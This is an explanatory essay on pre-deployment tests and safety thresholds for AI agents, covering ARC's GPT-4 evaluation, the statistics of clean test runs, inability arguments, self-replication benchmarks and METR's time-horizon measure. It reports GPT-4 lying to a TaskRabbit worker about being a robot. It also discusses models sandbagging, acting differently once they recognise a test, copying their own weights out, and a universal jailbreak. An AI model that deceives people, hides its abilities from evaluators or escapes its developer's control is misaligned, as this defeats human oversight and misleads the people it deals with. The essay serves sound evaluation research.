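# Can pre-deployment tests set reliable safety thresholds for AI agents?

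## What developers test before release and what a threshold is

Pre-deployment tests are the trials a company runs on a language model before releasing it to the public. Many test ordinary quality, such as whether the model answers medical questions correctly. Others test for danger by measuring how much harm the model could do if it acted on its own or if somebody misused it, and whether it tends to go beyond its instructions. Since 2023, the large developers have tied the results of their danger tests to written rules. Under these rules, a result past a stated threshold should lead to stronger safeguards, a delayed release or a halt to development. People disagree about how far the tests can be relied on.

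### Agents, tests and thresholds

A language model by itself only writes text. It becomes an *agent* when it is connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and can pursue a task over many steps. An agent asked to repair a web shop, for example, opens the code, changes a file, runs the shop's checks, reads the error message and tries again. The software around the model is called a *scaffold*. It passes the goal to the model, carries out the commands that the model writes and feeds the results back in. A scaffold can be simple. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, built one for GPT-4 that was a loop letting the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. Tests of an agent therefore measure the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model.

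A *capability test* measures what a model can do. In one task from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model was given access to a cloud-computing account and had to use it to run an open-source language model that answered requests over the web. GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials on the set of tasks that included this one, though it completed some of the intermediate steps.

A *behavioural test*, or propensity test, measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A tester might forbid an agent to open a certain folder, give it a job that would go faster with the folder open, and count how often it looks inside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for two current models, has sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and not deceiving users.

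Much of the behaviour that worries testers falls under *power-seeking*, which means acquiring resources, access or influence, or resisting correction, beyond what the task allows. A small example would be an agent that is told to tidy a server and also creates an administrator account it doesn't need. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains the worry by arguing that resources and continued operation help with nearly any objective, so the best plan for most objectives includes securing them, even when the objective mentions neither. This is a theoretical claim about plans, so testers still have to find out whether a given model acts on them.

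A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards, delay release or stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an announcement of September 2026, reports that the company concluded its model Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover security holes that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to break in through them, with no human directing it along the way. Under OpenAI's policy, that conclusion required stronger safeguards. The threshold describes an effect in the world, which OpenAI could not safely measure by letting Astra attack real systems such as those of banks. A test instead produces a score on a set of tasks.

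### The GPT-4 test and the first company policies

The best-known early test of this kind took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI gave ARC early access to assess the risk of power-seeking. ARC wanted to know whether a program built on GPT-4, running on a rented cloud computer with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current one, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

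ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but it had tested only early versions that OpenAI did not release, and it could not fine-tune them (train them further for the tasks). OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the final version could handle longer texts and solve some problems better, both of which were relevant to what had limited the early versions. It added that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version itself before anyone could judge it reliably. When the same group later compared the released version with the early one on a newer set of tasks, the released version completed three more.

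People outside the field mostly remember that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and lied to him about being a robot. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), press coverage presented this as a model spontaneously hiring a human and inventing a cover story. But the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, which ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, published afterwards, shows that the prompt stated that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs, named a paid service that could, and instructed it to hire a human to open an account there. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out the model's commands by hand and typed back what the browser showed. When the model got stuck on another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that text with a hint to go back to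 the worker.

Then the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, and it claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie nobody had supplied. The worker solved the puzzle, but the CAPTCHA expired before the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the session. The episode is weak evidence of the model's ability, because a human helped with the hard part and the task still failed. It is somewhat better evidence of the model's behaviour, though it is only one conversation.

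ARC Evals later became METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own. The report that followed, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The researchers tried four agents on 12 tasks and found them far from having this ability. They also made the method stricter by stepping in only to get past a model's refusals and no longer helping an agent that was stuck.

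*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set out how tests of this sort might govern decisions. It argued that developers need to know both whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has the propensity to use them harmfully. Under its proposed rule, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong ends. The developer may then release it only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from behavioural tests, that it will act as intended. The paper also recommended that sufficiently worrying results delay a planned training run or pause one in progress.

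Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The dangers they covered most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Only some covered autonomous replication, the subject of ARC's test.

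### One test from beginning to end

Developers today start a test with a threat scenario, a description of how a model's abilities might lead to severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how the Forum's members do this. Specialists in fields such as biosecurity help develop the scenario, which determines what developers test. ARC Evals wrote an example protocol around a different kind of scenario, in which an AI system carries out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without depending on a human. This could happen even if the system had no bad goals of its own, for example if a thief stole the model and told it what to do.

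Testers can seldom stage the event they fear, for legal, ethical and financial reasons, so they use proxy tests, which are measurable sets of tasks that stand in for it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes several ways to build an argument from these tests. A developer can show that the new model is weaker on relevant benchmarks than an older one it already judged safe. It can also look for a bottleneck. For example, if experts think that novices fail at making biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer can test whether the model makes up for that lack. Or it can simulate a long stretch of the scenario, with some novices using the model and others working without it, and compare how far each group gets. The tasks in the ARC Evals protocol range from questions that take a person a minute or two to finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm that turns its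 computers into a botnet, which takes a person between 64 and 256 hours.

Testers next try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They adjust the prompts and the scaffold, and fine-tune the model where they can, using practice tasks that they keep separate from the real ones. ARC Evals suggests stopping when another team could not rapidly and predictably raise the score. The protocol also sets the computing budget for each task at no less than twice the cost of paying a human to do it.

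The testers run each task several times, because the same agent with the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. Someone should read the transcripts of failures, in case the task or the scaffold was at fault. Turning the results into a score involves a lot of convention, as the ARC Evals method shows. It sorts tasks into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, where level L holds tasks that take a person between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. It averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages. If the sum is S, the score in hours is 4^S / 60. An agent that succeeds at 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks on the five lowest levels, and at none above, has a sum of 3.34 and a score of about 1.7 hours. This is an early form of the time horizon, which has since become the usual measure of what agents can do.

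Before comparing a score with the threshold, a developer has to adjust it upward for what the model might do after further training or with better tools. If the developer wants 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, and the score's 95% interval still includes the threshold, it has to run all the tasks again or treat the model as above it. Someone must also have decided what score corresponds to danger. ARC Evals did not feel able to defend a full mapping from scores to danger, but it offered one cautious bound. If a model scored under one hour, ARC Evals thought it unlikely that keeping the model, releasing it or training a moderately larger one would carry a risk of catastrophe above 0.1%.

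Developers then decide whether a model can proceed, and they no longer do so only at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment (staff use the model for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it with additional safeguards.

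Finally, the developer publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and the conclusions it drew from them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, because it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. On AI research, the company judges the model far from able to substitute for its scientists and engineers, and finds no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Each of these findings is a judgement that people at Anthropic made based on test scores.

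### Who runs the tests, and on which model

Much of the testing happens inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026. The developer's own researchers are well placed to do it because they know the model's design and have fuller access to it than an outsider who can only send it prompts. Shevlane and colleagues thought there was no substitute for this knowledge and access, but they also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to be involved. Outside groups now doing this work include METR, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and misaligned behaviour, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

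External evaluators' access to models varies a good deal. Until recently, they often received the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo objects that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is already using the model internally, and asks for evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it is moving into that work itself, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest.

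Outside evaluators sometimes test a version that never reaches the public. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR received an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. ARC was in the opposite position in 2023. Safeguards can also change late. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which is a general method of getting round the model's refusals. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that AISI could not verify the final configuration. OpenAI also had no obligation to heed AISI.

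Testers may also get no access to a model at all. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. It was also unlikely to test Claude Opus 5.5 or two other OpenAI models, because the White House had reportedly asked both companies to let American authorities test first.

### From a score to a restriction

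Getting from a test score to a rule about what a developer may do takes four inferences, and ARC's test of GPT-4 already involved all of them.

A model's test score may not reflect its full ability. GPT-4 failed to replicate itself when tested with a simple scaffold and no fine-tuning. It may have lacked the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Later models may also sandbag, which means deliberately underperform.

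A test of what a model can do may also be presented as a test of what it tends to do. OpenAI presented ARC's work as an assessment of power-seeking, but ARC tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself when a prompt gave it that objective. A model might be able to do this but never try, or it might try and do it very badly.

Even if both of those held, developers would still have to infer from test results how a model will behave in use. Users bring tools and instructions that no tester thought of, and many copies of a model may run at once. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently.

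The last step, from a test result to a restriction, depends on what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, which no test of the model can determine. ARC Evals listed this probability among the things a developer must specify before it can set a threshold. Its example was a risk below 1% over a company's whole lifetime, which might mean keeping the risk from the next few increases in a model's size below 0.1%.

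## What a test score can and cannot rule out

An agent that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but a failure shows only that it couldn't do the task with the prompt, scaffold and budget the testers gave it. One success can therefore support a *rule-in*, the claim that a model has an ability. A *rule-out* is the claim that a model lacks an ability, and it has to cover attempts that nobody has made yet. A developer who releases a model without extra safeguards because it scored low is relying on a rule-out.

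*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. In one of its examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the security flaws of a certain type in one test. When other researchers gave it a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt.

A failed test can give some evidence of an upper bound on what a model can do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) points out, for example, that GPT-2, a model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The evidence is stronger when the model fails badly and the testers tried hard to make it succeed. A passed test sets a lower bound, but not a perfectly firm one, because a model that succeeds on a practice network may still fail on a real one.

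How thorough testing must be to rule out a danger also depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, testers only need to be better at bringing out the model's abilities than the people who might misuse it. That is plausible if those people are amateurs, but much less so if they work for a hostile state, particularly one that has stolen the model. If the worry is a model that acts on its own, Barnett and Thiergart note that it might use abilities that no human tester found.

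### Counting clean runs

Suppose testers want to know how often an agent opens a folder that its instructions forbid. They run it 300 times and it never does. If the runs are independent and the agent opens the folder with probability p on each, the chance that it never does so in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

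For 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, so the result is consistent with any true rate from zero to about 1%. If users then start a million runs a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 forbidden openings a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the testers would need three million clean runs.

Doctors have the same problem with new operations. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites 1995 advice that surgeons report an upper bound on the rate of complications that have not yet occurred. Kaur (2026) says in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that AI developers could do the same at no cost. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect result puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the rate of harmful answers.

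Whether that is useful depends on how common the harm is. Kaur compares two hypotheses about the harm rate, one twice as high as the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, finding no harm in 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. So a test of ordinary size gives a good deal of evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, which include most of the catastrophic failures.

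### Two weak assumptions

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. Test runs seldom are, because testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, and an agent that behaves well on one version will probably behave well on the others. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each family of similar tasks and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 300 runs in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent runs and raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 3.4%. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the similarity between tasks always makes a clean record look better than it is.

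Attempts by human experts are even easier to overcount. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each one on the last reply, has made one attempt. In the worst case, the model recognises the test and behaves well throughout, so the testers learn little more from a thousand clean runs than from one.

The rule also assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as the tasks in real use. Without some such assumption, a test with no misbehavior puts no limit on the rate of misbehavior in real use, however many runs it contains, because the agent might misbehave only on a kind of task that the test omits and users constantly request. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some difference is expected, since prompts that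 imitate attackers should differ from ordinary ones. A comparison with real attacks would be more informative, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

Testers can correct for a known difference between the tasks in a test and those in real use. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) weight each test run by how much more or less often its task occurs in real use than in the test. Before release, a developer may have to guess these weights.

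The same researchers mainly address kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. After fixing a known fault, such as an agent leaking passwords, a developer wants to know how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind. Biologists have long used the same mathematics to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. A developer who recalculates an ordinary bound on this chance after every session, and stops testing as soon as the result is acceptable, will stop too early more often than the stated 5% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore constructed a bound that stays valid no matter when the developer stops.

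They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had sorted the failures into 538 categories. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to say with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. They counted any concrete failure, dangerous or not, so the 10% isn't a probability of disaster. But the result gives an idea of how much testing it can take before new kinds of failure become rare.

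### Forecasting rare events

A record of passes and failures omits how likely each prompt was to draw a harmful answer. A prompt that drew a harmless answer may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast events too rare to turn up in a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic and tested the company's own models.

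They first estimate the probability p that the model's answer to each prompt in a small test set will show the bad behaviour, either by drawing many answers to the same prompt or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds rises linearly with the logarithm of n, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in real use.

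In tests on instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across the experiments on the single most dangerous prompt, the forecasting method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, rather than only the worst ones, underestimated it in 72%.

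Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasting method on power-seeking. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no instruction in the small sample made the bad answer more likely than not, their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer in the large sample was off by 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simpler method was off by 0.18.

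These are good results for a hard problem, but they cover only part of it. The researchers forecast for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, and they drew both sets from the same source, so the method accounts for more users but not for different kinds of users. They also note that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does in more open situations. Repeated sampling is also harder with agents, because running a day-long task a hundred times takes far more time and computing power than drawing a hundred answers to a short question.

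### How far a pass should change one's mind

Developers usually have some idea of what a new model can do before they test it, for instance from what the previous one could do. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and the test would miss 40 of them. The other 800 would all pass. So 40 of the 840 models that pass, or about 5%, would have the ability. If the test detected only 40% of the models with the ability, it would miss 120, and about 13% of the models that pass would have it.

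A second test that also catches 80% would bring the 5% down to 1%, but only if it misses for different reasons than the first. Two tests that rely on the same weak scaffold are not much better than one.

A high catch rate means little if the test also fails most safe models. In Kaur's example, attackers get a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones. Of the same 1,000 models, 20 dangerous ones and 120 safe ones would pass, so a model that passes still has a 14% chance of being dangerous. That is slightly higher than the chance after passing the test that catches only 40% of dangerous models but raises no false alarms. When developers report how often their attacks succeed, but not how often the same attacks succeed against an acceptable model, readers lack a figure they need to interpret the result.

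The catch rate is hard to know. Testers can measure it by taking a model that certainly has the ability, called a positive control, and counting how often their test reveals it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report the rate. Even a measured rate may be too optimistic, because a model that hides its ability during tests is harder to catch than a control that doesn't.

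Whether 5% is low enough depends on how much worse a miss (releasing a dangerous model) is than a false alarm (holding back a safe one). To minimize expected loss, the developer should release the model only when the odds of danger are below the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. In the example with the 80% test, the odds after a pass are 40 to 800, or 1 to 20, so release makes sense if a miss is less than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With the 40% test, the limit is about 7 times.

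These ratios look far too small for catastrophes. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a delay, the test has to catch at least 96% of dangerous models. By the rule of three, testers can show this with about 75 independent attempts on a positive control without a miss, which is laborious but possible. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the test has to catch at least 99.96%, and testers need about 7,500 such attempts, which is impractical when each one takes a week of expert work.

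False alarms still deserve some weight, because a delay postpones whatever good the model would do and may send customers to a less careful competitor. The harm depends on how the developer responds, since halting development does far more harm than testing for two more weeks. So it makes sense to start with a test that raises the alarm easily, then use a slower and more exact one before doing anything drastic. The developer bears most of the burden of a delay, but much of the harm from a miss falls on other people, so a developer left to itself will probably tolerate too many misses.

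### Safety buffers

A test result that rules out a dangerous capability goes out of date as developers improve their models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that developers can't test all the time. A sensible developer therefore sets its alarm threshold below the level it considers dangerous, leaving a gap called the *safety buffer*.

Suppose that ability doubles every four months and that tests are six months apart. Between two tests, ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 16 hours, the safety threshold has to be 5.7 hours, because a model that scores just under 5.7 today may have a successor at 16 by the next test. With a doubling time of three months, the factor rises to 4 and the threshold falls to 4 hours. Better scaffolds require a larger buffer, since they can improve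 a model that has already passed. If they could double its time horizon, the buffer in the original example would have to cover a factor of 5.7, and the threshold would have to be 2.8 hours.

This arithmetic assumes that danger grows in step with the score, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt. Developers hope that a model will show some milder ability, as a warning, before it shows the dangerous one. But the time between the two might be shorter than the time between tests, or both might arrive together, for example because a new way of prompting improves both at once. Steady growth in past scores is some evidence against a sudden jump, but those scores measure performance on test tasks, and the buffer has to cover the ability to do harm.

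*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of testing programmes, recommends dividing effort between tests for the most severe abilities and tests for abilities close to what the best current models can do. This split limits how long a crossed threshold can go unnoticed. If the worry is a model that acts against its developer, the buffer must also cover internal deployment.

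### The argument from inability

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For AI, the simplest safety case is the *inability argument* that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. Clymer and colleagues compare this to a diamond that is safe from a robber because the robber is an infant.

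Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Together with the general version by Clymer and colleagues, it shows what a developer has to establish:

1. The testers have thought of the ways of causing harm that matter. They will miss some, so they have to argue that they are about as inventive as the people, or the model, they are worried about. Goemans and colleagues see no reliable way to test in advance for entirely new kinds of cyberattack and fall back on monitoring after release.
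2. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not do the real thing. In the cyber template, the fear is that a model will enable a technical non-expert to work at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how real apprentices score. Commercial pressure may also tempt a developer to pick tasks at which its model happens to be bad.
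3. The model fails these tasks even after the testers fine-tune it on examples of success.
4. Fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it. This can go wrong if there are too few examples, or if the model would succeed by a different route from the one they show. A hostile state may also have better examples than the testers do.
5. The model will remain incapable for as long as people use it, although they will build better scaffolds and may train it further.

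Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to each claim. If each of these five claims independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%. If any of them is false, the developer no longer has an argument that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

As models improve, the premise that they will remain incapable is likely to fail first. A model far below the threshold can gain a good deal from better scaffolds and still be harmless, but one just below it may fail every task during the test and pass them a month later, when somebody publishes a better scaffold. The developer could then withdraw the model, but only if it has kept the weights secure and is watching for such improvements.

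Soon afterwards, the models pass the tasks. Clymer and colleagues thought that inability arguments could be strong for weak systems but would not last, because an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about Astra in cybersecurity, because it concluded that the model met its Critical threshold. It also becomes harder to argue that an agent is harmless because it has no money or servers. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a highly autonomous system could acquire them without its operator intending it.

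A developer in this position has to argue either that its safeguards would stop the model or that the model would not try to cause harm. The first argument still requires capability tests, to measure whether the model can get around the safeguards. The second requires evidence about how the model behaves when it has a choice.

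## Tests of what agents can do on their own

The first tests of autonomous action were about self-replication. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave agents twelve tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest, such as finding a password in a file system. The researchers warned that these results could not rule out self-replication by near-future agents, and they expected that fine-tuning could make the existing models substantially more competent.

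When an agent fails a hard task, the failure alone doesn't show how close it came to succeeding. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 models. They split tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet into milestones. When an agent got stuck, a human expert helped it, and the researchers counted the help in bits of information. Picking the best of eight actions that the model proposes counts as three bits, because 2^3 = 8. The fewer bits an agent needs, the closer it is to succeeding alone. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

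### Testing self-replication in parts

AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own weights out of the developer's systems, getting the copy running elsewhere, and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were counted. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

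These scores count a task as solved if any one of ten tries succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 7% of independent tries will solve a task about half the time by this count, so a score above 50% doesn't mean the agent is reliable. Counting this way makes sense if failed tries have no consequences for the agent, but outside the test, a failed identity check might get the agent's account closed.

It is also hard to estimate from component scores how likely an agent is to complete the whole task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at each of four stages would get through all four only 41% of the time, if a single failure ended the attempt. The figure could be higher if the agent can retry, or lower if the hardest part falls between the stages, where no task tests it. Component tests give the clearest evidence when agents always fail at something they would need to do. Even then, testers have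 to consider workarounds, since an agent that can't pass an identity check might use a stolen account.

Success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In cybersecurity, AISI also tests agents on practice networks called *ranges*, where an agent has to carry out all the steps of an attack in sequence. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, AISI found in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete such an attack from start to finish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly did slightly better. AISI expected this ability to threaten only weak, unprotected networks at first. A range shows whether an agent can connect the steps, but testers still have to judge how much harder a well-defended network would be.

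### Research tasks with a time limit

Developers also worry about agents that can do AI research, because such agents could speed up the development of their successors. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) at METR built *RE-Bench* to compare agents with human experts at this work. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip or predicting from small experiments how best to train a larger model. For the comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

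The agents worked quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

A tester would have concluded that agents were far better than people at research engineering if the time limit had been two hours, and the reverse if it had been 32. A threshold such as "as good as an expert researcher" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the length of the work. METR's next measure used that length as its unit.

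### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. It describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can run. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

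METR measures how long tasks take by paying people to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the contractors as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. The contractors have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

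METR chooses a scaffold, then runs the agent six times on each task. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

The results for each model go into a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

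On METR's first suite of tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, or 3.42 doublings. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.41 per doubling, so each time the task gets twice as long, the model's odds of success fall by about a third.

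The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If the curve is right, the rate drops to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, only after task length doubles another 5.4 times beyond the time horizon of 289 minutes. The model would therefore complete one in ten tasks that take a person roughly 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. People who hear that its time horizon is about five hours may wrongly assume that it can't do longer tasks.

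### Rare successes

Many thresholds depend on what an agent can do at low success rates. A company needs an agent that does its accounts to succeed nearly every time, but someone using an agent to break into a bank may be content with one success in ten, because he can run it again. With a 10% chance on each independent try, 22 tries give a 90% chance of at least one success. The same applies to an agent trying to copy itself out of a developer's systems, if nobody notices the failures.

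The prediction that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed at 10% of 200-hour tasks extrapolates far past the data, since the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. It also depends on using a logistic curve, which is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so results on short tasks affect the prediction for very long ones. The same curve puts the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which is hard to believe of a model that can work for hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 1% horizon would have similar problems, with tasks that each take months.

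Repeated tries may also help less than the calculation implies. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 10% success rate might mean that a model has a one-in-ten chance at every task of that length, or that it can always do one task in ten and never the others. In the second case, running the agent 22 times would not help on a task it can't do. A threshold would then need to depend on whether the model can do the dangerous task, and its average success rate on other tasks of the same length is poor evidence of that.

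Some evidence from real work suggests that success falls gradually as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That corresponds to a slope of about 0.46 per doubling of task length, close to the 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.5. The match may be partly luck, since the models and tasks differ. OpenAI's tasks are also all much shorter than 200 hours.

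### How exact the figures are

METR estimates its uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. It repeatedly draws a random set of task families, tasks and runs from the ones it has, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval, which shows roughly how much the horizon might have differed if METR had written different tasks of the same kind.

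The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its first suite, of 170 tasks, with one of 228, and increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new suite, the model's horizon rose to 320 minutes, and the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes.

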